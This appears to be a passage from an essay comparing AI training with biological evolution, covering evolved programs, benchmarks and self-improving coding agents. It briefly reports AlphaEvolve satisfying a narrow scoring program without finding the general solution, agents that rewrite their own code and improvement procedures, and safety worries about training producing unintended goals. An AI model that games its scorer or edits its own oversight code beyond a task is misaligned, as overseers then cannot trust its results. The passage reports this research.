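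The proposed explanation is that fine-tuning has a low effective dimension, meaning that only a few directions matter much to the score. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta found independent evidence for this in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020). They adjusted a few new numbers, each of which moved all of a model's parameters together in a fixed random direction. On one task, adjusting 200 such numbers achieved 90% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites later work in which a model learned mathematical reasoning through changes to just 13 parameters.

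The explanation has limits. A direction that is flat for Sudoku may not be flat for other abilities, which could explain why Abdi and colleagues saw forgetting and others did not. *Hyper-ES* (2026) calls direct evolution strategies "ineffective and unstable" for large language models, because the useful part of each change is so small. It proposes restricting the search to a few directions that gradient descent has already found helpful, which would make the effective dimension low by design.

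A low effective dimension also depends on having a model that already works. Pre-training has to build abilities from nothing, and the number of copies mattered much more there. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch with between 2 and 1,048,576 copies per step. The run with two copies did much worse than those with more. The run with the most copies reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text, better than the 3.58 of a model of similar size trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data per step. But it used about 180 times as many GPU-hours, and the two models had different designs. The comparison model also used plain stochastic gradient descent, which is usually a poor choice for language models of its type, so a stronger baseline might have reversed the result.

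## What in biology does a training run correspond to?

Even a perfect mathematical match between natural selection and gradient descent would leave open which biological process a training run resembles. An animal's abilities come from evolution, which changes its species' genes over many generations, and from learning, which changes its own brain during its life. A language model also gains abilities in two ways. Gradient descent adjusts its parameters during training. Afterwards, with the parameters fixed, the model can still pick up a new task from instructions or examples in a user's text. Researchers call this in-context learning.

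The time argument depends on whether a training run is compared with evolution or with a childhood. A run seems extremely short next to billions of years of evolution, but its 15 trillion tokens of text seem like a huge amount next to what a child takes in.

### Evolution, a lifetime or something in between

The AI researcher Jacob Buckman argues in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that evolution is a better match for training than human learning, which is what most people compare it with. Like training, evolution is slow and takes a lot of resources, and it compresses a huge amount of past experience into DNA, much as training compresses text into parameters. Human learning has no separate training phase, uses far less text, and rarely wipes out one skill while adding another. In-context learning then corresponds to a human lifetime, because it deals with experience as it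 arrives and can produce a new skill from a few examples.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, takes a different view in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities about as broad as a person's). He compares the training run to a person's learning over a lifetime, and the trained model to the way an adult thinks. In his analogy, the human genome corresponds to the code that engineers write to train the model, and evolution's only counterpart is the engineers themselves.

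Byrnes bases this on what automated search is good for. An image classifier takes little compute to run and is far too complicated to write by hand, so it makes sense to let a search find it. A learning algorithm takes a lot of compute to run, which makes it hard to test many candidates, and it rests on a few simple principles that people can work out. He adds that people designed every well-known learning algorithm, just as they designed aircraft without rerunning the evolution of birds. Writing in the days of GPT-3, an early large language model, he granted that one could call GPT-3 itself a learning algorithm that a search had found, but doubted that this kind of learning would be enough for AGI.

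Quintin Pope makes a related argument in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* When an animal dies, what it learned usually dies with it, and only its genes reach the next generation. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Human culture let some of that learning survive. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than evolution. These figures are rough guesses, and they treat one update to a brain as worth at least as much as a whole generation of selection. But his argument depends only on the general point that nearly all the learning during animals' lifetimes was lost. AI developers put most of their computation into one large model, rather than training millions of small ones, deleting them all and then slightly adjusting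 the design. They therefore can't make a similar gain by preserving learning that would otherwise be lost.

Others place training between evolution and learning. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that training a network has to do the work of both. He thought "supervised evolution" would be just as accurate, or inaccurate, a name as "supervised learning", the engineering term for training on examples with known answers. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025) that he thinks of pre-training as "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point with knowledge and ability built in. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that pre-training and reinforcement learning both fall between human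 evolution and human learning, and that in-context learning falls between a person's long-term and short-term learning.

### How well the comparisons fit

Language models train on far more text than a person takes in, which is a problem for the view that training is like a lifetime. Someone who heard or read 100,000 words a day for 20 years would take in 730 million, while K2-Horizon's largest model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, roughly 20,000 times as many. The gap would be smaller if we counted everything a child sees, hears and touches. Byrnes could also reply that today's learning algorithms are worse than the brain's, since he expected later inventions to improve on those behind GPT-3. From Buckman's comparison we would expect models to need a lot of data, but we can't say how much, because nobody knows how to convert the lives of our ancestors into tokens.

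Learning speed also supports Buckman's view, but in-context learning resembles a lifetime's learning much less in durability than in speed. Teaching a model a skill by gradient descent usually takes many examples, whereas a few in its context may be enough. Amodei says that models with a context of up to a million tokens are very good at learning within it. But people keep much of what they learn for decades, while a model with fixed parameters keeps nothing from one session to the next unless something saves the text and supplies it again. Byrnes compared a mind that had stopped updating itself to an amnesiac for this reason.

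Patel suggested a reason why the two kinds of learning differ so much. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which leaves only 0.07 bits of parameter storage per token. While the model is running, it stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, or 35 million times as much. Karpathy likened knowledge in the parameters to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the context to working memory. The storage ratio exaggerates the difference in what the model learns, because the space used to store a token can far exceed the information it carries. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 250,000 conveys at most 18 bits.

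Innate abilities are a problem for both Buckman's and Byrnes's analogies. If training is evolution, a freshly trained model should resemble a newborn, but Buckman concedes that it is far ahead of any baby. If the engineers' code is the genome, a network should have useful abilities before training, just as animals have innate ones. Zador points out that a colt can walk within hours and that spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice dig burrows in the style of their biological parents even when mothers of another species raise them. An untrained language model produces gibberish. Its code does fix an architecture, and some architectures build in knowledge. Convolutional networks, for example, apply the same small filters across a whole image, because an object looks much the same wherever it appears. But this built-in knowledge is very little compared with a colt's ability to walk.

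Placing training between evolution and learning avoids all these mismatches, but mainly because the comparison is so loose. A process somewhere between the two could need almost any amount of data and start with almost any amount of structure. Patel raised a more specific objection with Karpathy, that evolution gives us a way of acquiring knowledge, while pre-training supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy answered that pre-training both stores facts and builds the internal mechanisms that make in-context learning possible. He would like to remove many of the facts from the network and keep what remains as a "cognitive core". He also thinks that in-context learning may run something like a small gradient descent inside the network, which would make it harder to distinguish the search from the learner it produced.

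### A recipe for a brain

Patel's objection points to the main physical difference between the two processes. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each letter is one of four possibilities, so it carries 2 bits, and the whole genome holds at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. *Lost in translation* compares this to the capacity of an old compact disc.

The genome is far too small to hold a complete list of the brain's connections. Zador assumes 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ in total. Identifying one neuron takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so the list would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 600,000 times the genome's capacity, even without recording the strength of each connection. At one bit per connection, the conservative figure in *Lost in translation*, the total would still be about 17,000 times too large.

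Very small brains don't have this problem. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of every possible connection has 302², or about 91,000, entries. Its genome can hold about 200 million bits, so it could easily specify each connection, and the wiring is largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain.

A larger brain has to grow from rules. A rule as simple as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. Real rules are more elaborate. Growing nerve fibres, for instance, follow chemical markers on other cells, and much of the brain seems to consist of repeated modules. Experience then fills in the details. A young rat's brain forms a map of space the first time the rat explores outside the nest, but the map's contents depend on where the rat has been. Evolution therefore passes on rules for building a brain that learns, with some behaviour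 already built in.

Gradient descent sets the strength of each connection directly, without a recipe, and developers can copy the result exactly. At two bytes per parameter, K2-Horizon's largest model would take up 758 gigabytes, about 1,000 times as much as the human genome. Buckman raises this as an objection to his own comparison, because training may put more information into parameters than evolution put into DNA. One of his readers replied that the essential part of a model may be much smaller than the whole, because engineers favour dense networks partly for their speed on current hardware.

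### Squeezing a network through a genome

Zador suspected that the small size of the genome is useful. A rule that has to apply to millions of connections cannot depend on the quirks of a few, so a tight limit on genome size may favour rules that work in new situations. He called this limit a "genomic bottleneck" and suggested that imitating it could help networks learn quickly. He also noted that the marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times the size of ours, so the limit is not a fixed fact of biology.

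He and his colleagues later tested the idea in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), using a small "genomic" network to generate the weights of a larger one. Every neuron in the larger network has a label made of binary digits. The genomic network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the larger network briefly on a task, trained the genomic network to imitate the resulting weights, and then used it to generate new weights for the larger network. They repeated this cycle, 500 times in the case of handwritten digits.

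The test of innate ability was how well the generated network performed before any further training:

| Task | Compression | Before further training | Fully trained, without compression | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% | 10% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% | 10% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 92-fold | 76% | 89% | 10% |

In the most extreme of these cases, 613 numbers generated a network with 636,010 parameters. On the video game BeamRider, a network compressed about 3,500-fold still played nearly perfectly from its first game. A small set of numbers can therefore produce a network that works from the start, at least on small tasks. These results also lend some support to the idea that the essential part of a model could be much smaller than its parameter count suggests.

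The results for learning speed were less encouraging. On the colour photographs, the generated network started at a higher score but improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had reached that score through training. On pictures of clothing, a network generated for digits learned slightly more slowly than one with random weights. Generating the weights did help when the researchers transferred only the early layers from the photographs to a task of reading house numbers. The larger network reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes through the data when the genomic network generated its first layer, compared with 4.8 when they copied the original layer.

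In a simulation where a two-legged "cheetah" earns points for moving forward, ordinary networks often learned to make it tumble or slide on its body. Networks generated with 4.9-fold compression made it run normally, and they adapted faster when Shuvaev and colleagues increased gravity by 50%. This fits Zador's idea that compression favours general solutions, although the evidence comes from one simulated body and mild compression.

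Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, applied the method to networks made of repeated modules. In one task, a network had to determine whether the last *n* binary digits contained an odd number of ones, and the researchers added a module each time *n* increased. With 80 neurons per module, ordinary training has to set 6,400 new weights to link each added module to the previous one. A small generating network could produce these links for every module, and the number of trained parameters hardly grew as the task became harder. When modules were small, the generated links also withstood random damage better.

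Both experiments are poor models of evolution in one important respect. They use gradient descent throughout, and in Shuvaev and colleagues' method, each generation's learning directly shapes the next generation's genome. Biologists call this Lamarckian inheritance, and it is not how genes normally change. A more realistic simulation can select networks by their performance after a period of learning but pass on the weights they had before it. This approach produced almost the reverse of Shuvaev's result. On a pole-balancing task, the evolved networks did no better than untrained ones before learning. When the task was matching things with their attributes, such as a canary with flying, 4,000 generations of selection did not improve the networks' performance before training, but cut the training they needed from 1,597 passes through the data to 148.

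So inherited structure can improve either the starting point or the speed of learning, depending on what selection rewards. But to speed up learning by fewer than 1,500 passes, the simulated evolution used about 40 million, with 100 networks per generation and 100 passes for each. Those networks also passed on their weights without a genome to compress them, and they were tested only on tasks like the ones they had evolved for. Pope cites a similar case from machine learning, where a well-known nested method used 10 to 40 times as much computation on its inner loop as on its outer one. Other researchers later matched its performance with almost none of the inner loop.

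### Other differences

Evolution works on a population, which holds many variants at once and can recombine them. A training run usually has one set of parameters at a time. Developers sometimes train several copies and merge them, as the K2 Team did with its specialists, but this is a small part of the process.

Organisms also change one another's fitness landscapes, as the citrate users in Lenski's flask did by releasing food that their neighbours could use. Pre-training text does not change in response to the model. Reinforcement learning is closer to biology if the model's opponents or tasks change as it improves.

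A half-evolved eye has to be useful to a living animal, but a half-trained network doesn't have to be useful as long as the loss has a slope for training to follow. If training goes wrong, engineers can return to a saved copy, whereas evolution can't restore an extinct species. The loss is also an average over many predictions, so a network can make up for a disastrous mistake on one passage by doing well on others, while an animal that makes such a mistake may leave no offspring.

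Animals have bodies, and their actions determine much of what they experience next. During pre-training, a model receives the next batch of text regardless of what it predicted for the last one. That text also comes from people who could already think and write. Karpathy therefore says that AI developers are building "ghosts" rather than animals, because the models imitate human documents.

Researchers also disagree about what evolution implies about an AI's goals. Natural selection favoured reproduction, yet people want many other things, and some AI safety researchers fear that training could go wrong in a similar way. Pope replies that each modern person's brain learns its values afresh in the modern environment, rather than carrying over values it learned in the ancestral one. He therefore thinks we can learn little from the example about how a trained model will behave in new situations.

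### What depends on the comparison

Whichever comparison we choose, a slow search can produce a faster learner. Evolution did this with brains, and gradient descent has done it with in-context learning, though what a model learns in context lasts for much less time than what a brain learns. Under any of these comparisons, training and evolution also store their results in very different forms. One generation of selection is not equivalent to one step of gradient descent, so we cannot work out how many steps a network needs by counting generations.

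Training uses trillions of tokens, and whether that suggests a poor learning method depends on the biological comparison. If training corresponds to evolution, it doesn't, because evolution drew on the lives of countless animals. If training corresponds to a lifetime, the number suggests that today's algorithms learn from text far less efficiently than people do.

The time argument assumes that a training run corresponds to evolution. On Byrnes's view, the engineers' work corresponds to evolution, and the training run corresponds to a childhood. Evolution's billions of years could then still be evidence that a good learning algorithm is hard to design, but not that running one takes long. If training falls somewhere between evolution and childhood, so does the time it should take, and the comparison alone cannot narrow that range.

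## What has search on computers produced so far?

We can judge searches on computers by what they have produced without settling what a training run corresponds to in biology. Some researchers have tried to repeat evolution with programs that copy themselves inside a simulated world. AI developers have mostly relied on gradient descent. A newer method combines the two by having a trained language model propose changes to a program and using selection to keep the best.

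### Evolving programs from scratch

Around 1990, the biologist Thomas Ray wrote a short program that only copied itself, and released it in a simulated computer called Tierra. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes how the copies mutated and competed for memory and processor time. Ray set them no task, but some of their descendants became parasites on other programs, and others became symbiotic.

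A later system, Avida, also rewards programs for doing calculations. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it to test whether evolution can build a complex function when nobody specifies the steps in advance. Lenski also started the twelve flasks of bacteria.

Each organism in Avida is a loop of instructions of 26 possible kinds. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 copied the loop and 35 did nothing. A population held up to 3,600 organisms, and each newborn replaced a neighbour or its own parent. Random copying errors supplied the variation. An organism that computed certain logic functions on input numbers and output the results ran faster, so it reproduced faster.

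The hardest of the nine rewarded functions, EQU, compares two strings of 32 binary digits and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The only logic instruction available, NAND, outputs a 0 where both inputs are 1 and a 1 everywhere else. EQU needs at least five NANDs, plus other instructions that move the numbers into place, and an output with a single wrong digit earned nothing. The simplest functions doubled an organism's speed, while EQU multiplied it by 32. The researchers then varied which functions earned a reward:

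| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| All except one or two of the simpler eight | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The 360 populations covered 36 different sets of rewards, and EQU evolved at least once under each set, so no particular simpler function was necessary. When no simpler function earned a reward, EQU never evolved, even though those populations tried more genomes on average (21.5 million, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions earned rewards).

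Nilsson and Pelger chose the sequence of changes in their model of the eye, whereas Avida's populations found their own, and not every step raised fitness. In one population that Lenski and colleagues traced step by step, EQU appeared at the 111th change along the winning line of descent. The change just before it had disabled a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared. The first genome that could perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. Of those 35, 22 also served simpler functions.

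Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding useful intermediate stages, and answered that evolutionary theory requires such stages. This is a fair answer if the question is whether selection can build complex functions out of simple ones. But people chose the nine functions and made the rewards rise with difficulty, so the experiment cannot show how often such a series of useful stages exists elsewhere.

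### Replicators that nobody wrote

Tierra and Avida both begin with a hand-written ancestor. An experiment in *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) begins instead with a "primordial soup" of 131,072 strings, each made of 64 random bytes. Each string is code in a tiny programming language where only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. In each round, the computer joins strings in random pairs, runs each pair as one program, and then separates the halves. A program can overwrite itself and its partner, so a string that happens to copy itself onto its partner will tend to spread, even though nothing scores the strings.

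Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. They stopped another 1,000 runs after 128 rounds and found a takeover in only three. A hand-written replicator planted at the start took over in that time in 22% of runs, so lucky starting strings do not explain the 40%. Replicators also arose without any random mutation. The researchers concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another.

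Some of the same researchers have since revised this view. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a detector that recognises a replicator when it first appears, rather than after it has taken over. They counted how many programs each method went through, on average, before the first replicator:

| Method | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Programs interacting in pairs | 5 million |
| New random strings, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
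| New random strings, half of the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one useful non-instruction byte made more common | 94,000 |

Blind sampling can find a replicator faster than interaction does, although the replicator still needs other programs to copy itself onto in order to spread. But the fast versions depend on a mix of bytes that people chose to suit the problem, as the no-free-lunch theorem would lead us to expect. When Knierim and colleagues altered only 1% of the bytes in each round and made all values equally likely, the first replicator appeared only after 440 million programs, nearly 90 times as many as interaction needed.

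The programming language also matters. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw no replicators arise in billions of program runs, although a hand-written one quickly took over when they added it. The shortest replicator they could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 bytes in a modified version of the language. Evolution may be able to start by chance only where a working replicator can be very short.

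### Why artificial worlds stop inventing

Life has kept producing new forms for billions of years, but most artificial worlds adapt in an initial burst and then stagnate. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) calls this one of the most significant open problems in artificial life research. The property these worlds lack is called open-endedness. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that researchers have not fully agreed on a definition, and that some proposed measures make sense only inside Avida.

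Novelty can run out when there are no further functions to reward, as happened in Avida. In the population that Lenski and colleagues traced, organisms performed all nine rewarded functions from step 306 of 344 onwards. Living things, by contrast, create new opportunities for one another, as the citrate users did.

Recent attempts to overcome the problem either supply new goals automatically or remove goals. In *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), the Google model Gemma 3 proposes each new target for a simulation of lifelike patterns. Starting from the words "an extraterrestrial life", the simulation jumped between very different shapes. Such jumps produce variety but make it hard to get a sequence of stages that each build on the last. *TerraLingua* (2026) places language-model agents in a shared world without giving them an objective. Both systems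 use models that had already learned from human material, so neither is evolution from scratch.

*Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution* (2025) simulates the growth of technology. Above a critical threshold, some runs continue until they reach 10,000 generations or the simulation's upper limit on complexity. This helps identify conditions that favour sustained growth, but it cannot show that growth would continue without the limit on complexity.

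### What gradient descent has produced

Gradient descent has produced language models that write software, answer questions in most academic subjects and operate other programs. It is harder to tell how general these abilities are, because a model's training data may cover much of the internet and include a test's answers. The most informative tests are those whose contents have never been online.

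One of them is ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. It consists of small video games without instructions. The player must work out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning, and the score also depends on how few actions the player uses. To prevent memorisation, the foundation scores models on unpublished games. People can solve all the games. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best model scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's newest model.

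That figure comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. With a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context, Astra scored 99.9% on the same day. This suggests that the model's main remaining weakness was keeping track of what it had found out, rather than working out the rules. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Keeping the games hidden also doesn't rule out that the model had practised on similar ones, and success at a small game with a clear win is weak evidence of ability at work whose goal is vague.

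FrontierMath Tier 4 tests research-level mathematics. Specialists wrote new problems, each with a definite answer that a computer can check. The research organisation Epoch AI has kept nearly all of them unpublished. When the test launched in July 2025, the best score on its 50 problems was about 5%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) later corrected many errors and left 43 problems. The technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that Astra scored 97.6% on this version and then solved the last problem no AI had solved.

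The corrections make the two scores hard to compare exactly, but they are unlikely to explain most of such a large rise. Secrecy is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems. The test checks only final answers, so it does not measure whether a model can choose a worthwhile question or write a proof that other mathematicians can follow.

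The third measure is the length of tasks that models can complete. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. A later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

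METR keeps many of its tasks private, and a model can't complete a task of several hours by recalling one answer. But the tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike much of people's work. A model with a horizon of 16 hours also fails half of the tasks of that length, so it can't necessarily replace someone for two working days.

### Reliability and lasting learning

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of this unreliability in 2025. If an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

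2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *h* is its 50% horizon. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would then complete 99% of tasks only if they took people about 14 minutes or less. The estimate is too pessimistic if the agent can notice and repair its own mistakes, but it shows how much shorter a horizon becomes when the work has to be dependable.

More direct evidence comes from AI research itself. Help Net Security (2026) reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that OpenAI's agents needed human intervention on more than half of the 4–8 hour tasks they completed successfully. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they suggest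 that success on well-defined tasks may not carry over to research that requires judgement.

These models can also learn from few examples, at least on some puzzles, though sceptics have long doubted it. In ARC-AGI-1, an older test, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after some change and must apply the same change to a new grid. ARC Prize has verified a score of 98% on this test for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

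It still holds for lasting learning, because a model normally loses what it learns in context when the session ends. In 2025, Karpathy cited the lack of such continual learning as one reason he thought AGI was about a decade away.

### Letting a model choose the mutations

Schützenberger's objection to evolution was that random changes to a computer program almost always stop it working. A language model that has learned to program can make changes that usually leave a program working, which makes it practical to evolve ordinary software.

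Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes the best-known system of this kind. People supply a starting program and a second program that scores results. AlphaEvolve puts earlier programs from a database into a prompt, Google's Gemini models propose changes, and the scoring program runs each new version. The database stores the results, and an evolutionary algorithm selects programs for later prompts. The models' parameters don't change during the search, as *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out.

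AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (square tables of numbers) using fewer multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. If each 4×4 matrix is divided into four 2×2 blocks, his method takes 7 multiplications of blocks, each of which takes 7 multiplications of numbers, for a total of 49. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), this remained the best general method until AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers.

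Saving one multiplication matters because larger matrices consist of blocks within blocks, and the saving applies at every level. A matrix about a million numbers wide has ten levels of 4×4 blocks, so the new method needs (48/49)¹⁰, or 81%, as many multiplications as the old one. A method that Abraham Waksman published in 1970 uses 46 multiplications for two 4×4 matrices of numbers, but it requires *ab* to equal *ba*, which is not always true of blocks, so it does not give the same savings on larger matrices.

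AlphaEvolve found the new method indirectly, by evolving a program that looks for multiplication methods by gradient descent. It reached the successful version through 15 mutations, which changed the program's optimiser, loss function and starting values, among other things. Selection therefore improved a gradient search, using changes that models trained by gradient descent had proposed.

Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. At Google, it found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, and a faster routine that cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These are Google's own figures. AlphaEvolve became generally available as a Google Cloud service in July 2026, according to an update to the service's announcement (Vuskovic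 and Nawalgaria, 2025).

Other researchers have built on the same loop. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers* used an open version of it to look for tables of 0s and 1s that contain as many 1s as possible without forming certain patterns. For example, a 3×3 table can hold six 1s, but not seven, without any two rows and two columns meeting in four 1s. The method suits such problems well because a computer can check a proposed table immediately.

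### How much the model foresees

Variation produced by a language model is not blind in Campbell's sense. In Avida, a mutation replaces an instruction regardless of what the instruction was for. A language model reads the program, its score and sometimes its error messages, and proposes a change that fits the program's purpose. In Simonton's terms, *v* (prior knowledge of whether an idea will be useful) is greater than zero. Bickhard and Campbell would reply that this guidance came from an earlier search, the model's training.

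In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the guidance contributes. They recorded 121 runs of four open systems on 16 mathematical and programming tasks, with 100 rounds per run. They then took 36 of the changes that had set a new best score and gave a model the prompt behind each one ten more times. The new programs were almost never identical to the original, but they usually ran, and the median result recovered 76% of the original's score. We would not expect random mutations to do this.

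But the models' guidance is limited. They can't reliably tell in advance which changes will work, so the search still needs selection. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same lineage. The final best program was typically only four to six changes away from the starting one, so most of the 100 rounds went into branches that did not lead to it.

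Much of the later progress was also less inventive than it looked. On the mathematical tasks, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs and adjusted only their numerical constants, using a standard tuning method and 24 trials. For 13 of 15 programs, this equalled or beat the run's final best score. This suggests that simpler methods could produce much of the later improvement, although the tuning still depended on evolutionary search to find each program's structure first.

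Selection also rewards only what the scoring program checks. In one experiment in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), researchers asked AlphaEvolve for a construction that worked for every size *n*, but scored its programs only on perfect squares. It found the best solution for all perfect squares, sometimes by chance and without identifying the principle behind it. The program was also optimal for some other sizes, but not all.

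### Agents that rewrite their own code

If a language model can improve a program, it can also improve the program that controls the model. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", which would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests.

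The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. The agent examines records of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The modified agent joins an archive if it can still edit code. The system then picks the next parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. Even a poor agent has some chance of being picked, because a change that hurts at first may lead to a better agent later. The line that led to the best agent went through two such drops in performance, much as one of Avida's populations went through a harmful mutation on the way to EQU.

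The system produced 80 new agents over about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues then tested the best agents with other models and on tasks from a different benchmark:

| Test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of 3.5 | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
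| SWE-bench, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

SWE-bench has since lost credibility as a measure of coding ability. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that OpenAI had found faulty tests in at least 59% of the 138 problems it audited, and signs that some of the problems were in leading models' training data. These flaws matter less when comparing two agents that use the same model, because any memorised answers would help both. Memorised answers also don't easily explain the gains on the other benchmark.

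Both self-editing and the archive contributed. When the starting agent did all the editing, progress soon tapered off, and when the system always built on its latest version, one bad change hampered later ones. But the language model inside the agent never changed. Typical improvements were a more precise file-editing tool and a routine for making several attempts and choosing the best, so the search made better use of an existing ability rather than creating a new one.

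Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine have changed how the search chooses parents and edits. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), rates an agent by how well its descendants do. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 30.5% on Polyglot, compared with 27.1% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and ran 2.4 to 6.9 times as fast.

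In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that determines what to improve next. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents edit that procedure too. The agents added a lasting memory and a way to track their own performance. The researchers then took agents that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing robot rewards, and set them to improve at grading mathematics. Nearly all of the benefit that carried over came from the edited improvement procedure. The researchers caution that these experiments, which used fixed tasks and an unchanging language model, do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

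### Judging the results by breadth and by efficiency

An Avida organism has very little intelligence by Legg and Hutter's definition, because it can perform at most nine logic functions in one simulated world. It has none by Chollet's definition, because it learns nothing during its life. Avida is evidence for the narrower claim that selection without foresight can assemble a function far too complex to appear in one step.

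Under Legg and Hutter's definition, the case that search has produced intelligence is strongest for gradient descent. Similar training methods have produced models that can work out unfamiliar games, solve research-level mathematics problems and complete software tasks that take people hours. Unreliability lowers the reward a model can expect in each environment, but the range of environments it can handle is still very wide. However, this judgement is based on environments that people selected.

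Under Chollet's definition, the ARC-AGI-3 results are stronger evidence of intelligence than the mathematical results, because every game requires the player to learn something new. Astra's score is good evidence that a trained model can learn unfamiliar skills efficiently while it runs. But the definition also takes prior experience into account, and no test score shows how much of the model's success depends on having practised similar games.

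The hybrids are harder to classify because much of what they produce isn't an agent. A method for multiplying matrices, for example, doesn't pursue goals or learn. AlphaEvolve as a whole solves a wide range of problems, but only where people can supply an automatic score. The Darwin Gödel Machine produces agents, and their gains with other models and benchmarks are a modest increase in breadth. *Hyperagents* counts for more under Chollet's definition, because a better way of improving carried over to the new task.

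## Does the evolution of human minds show that engineers can build artificial ones?

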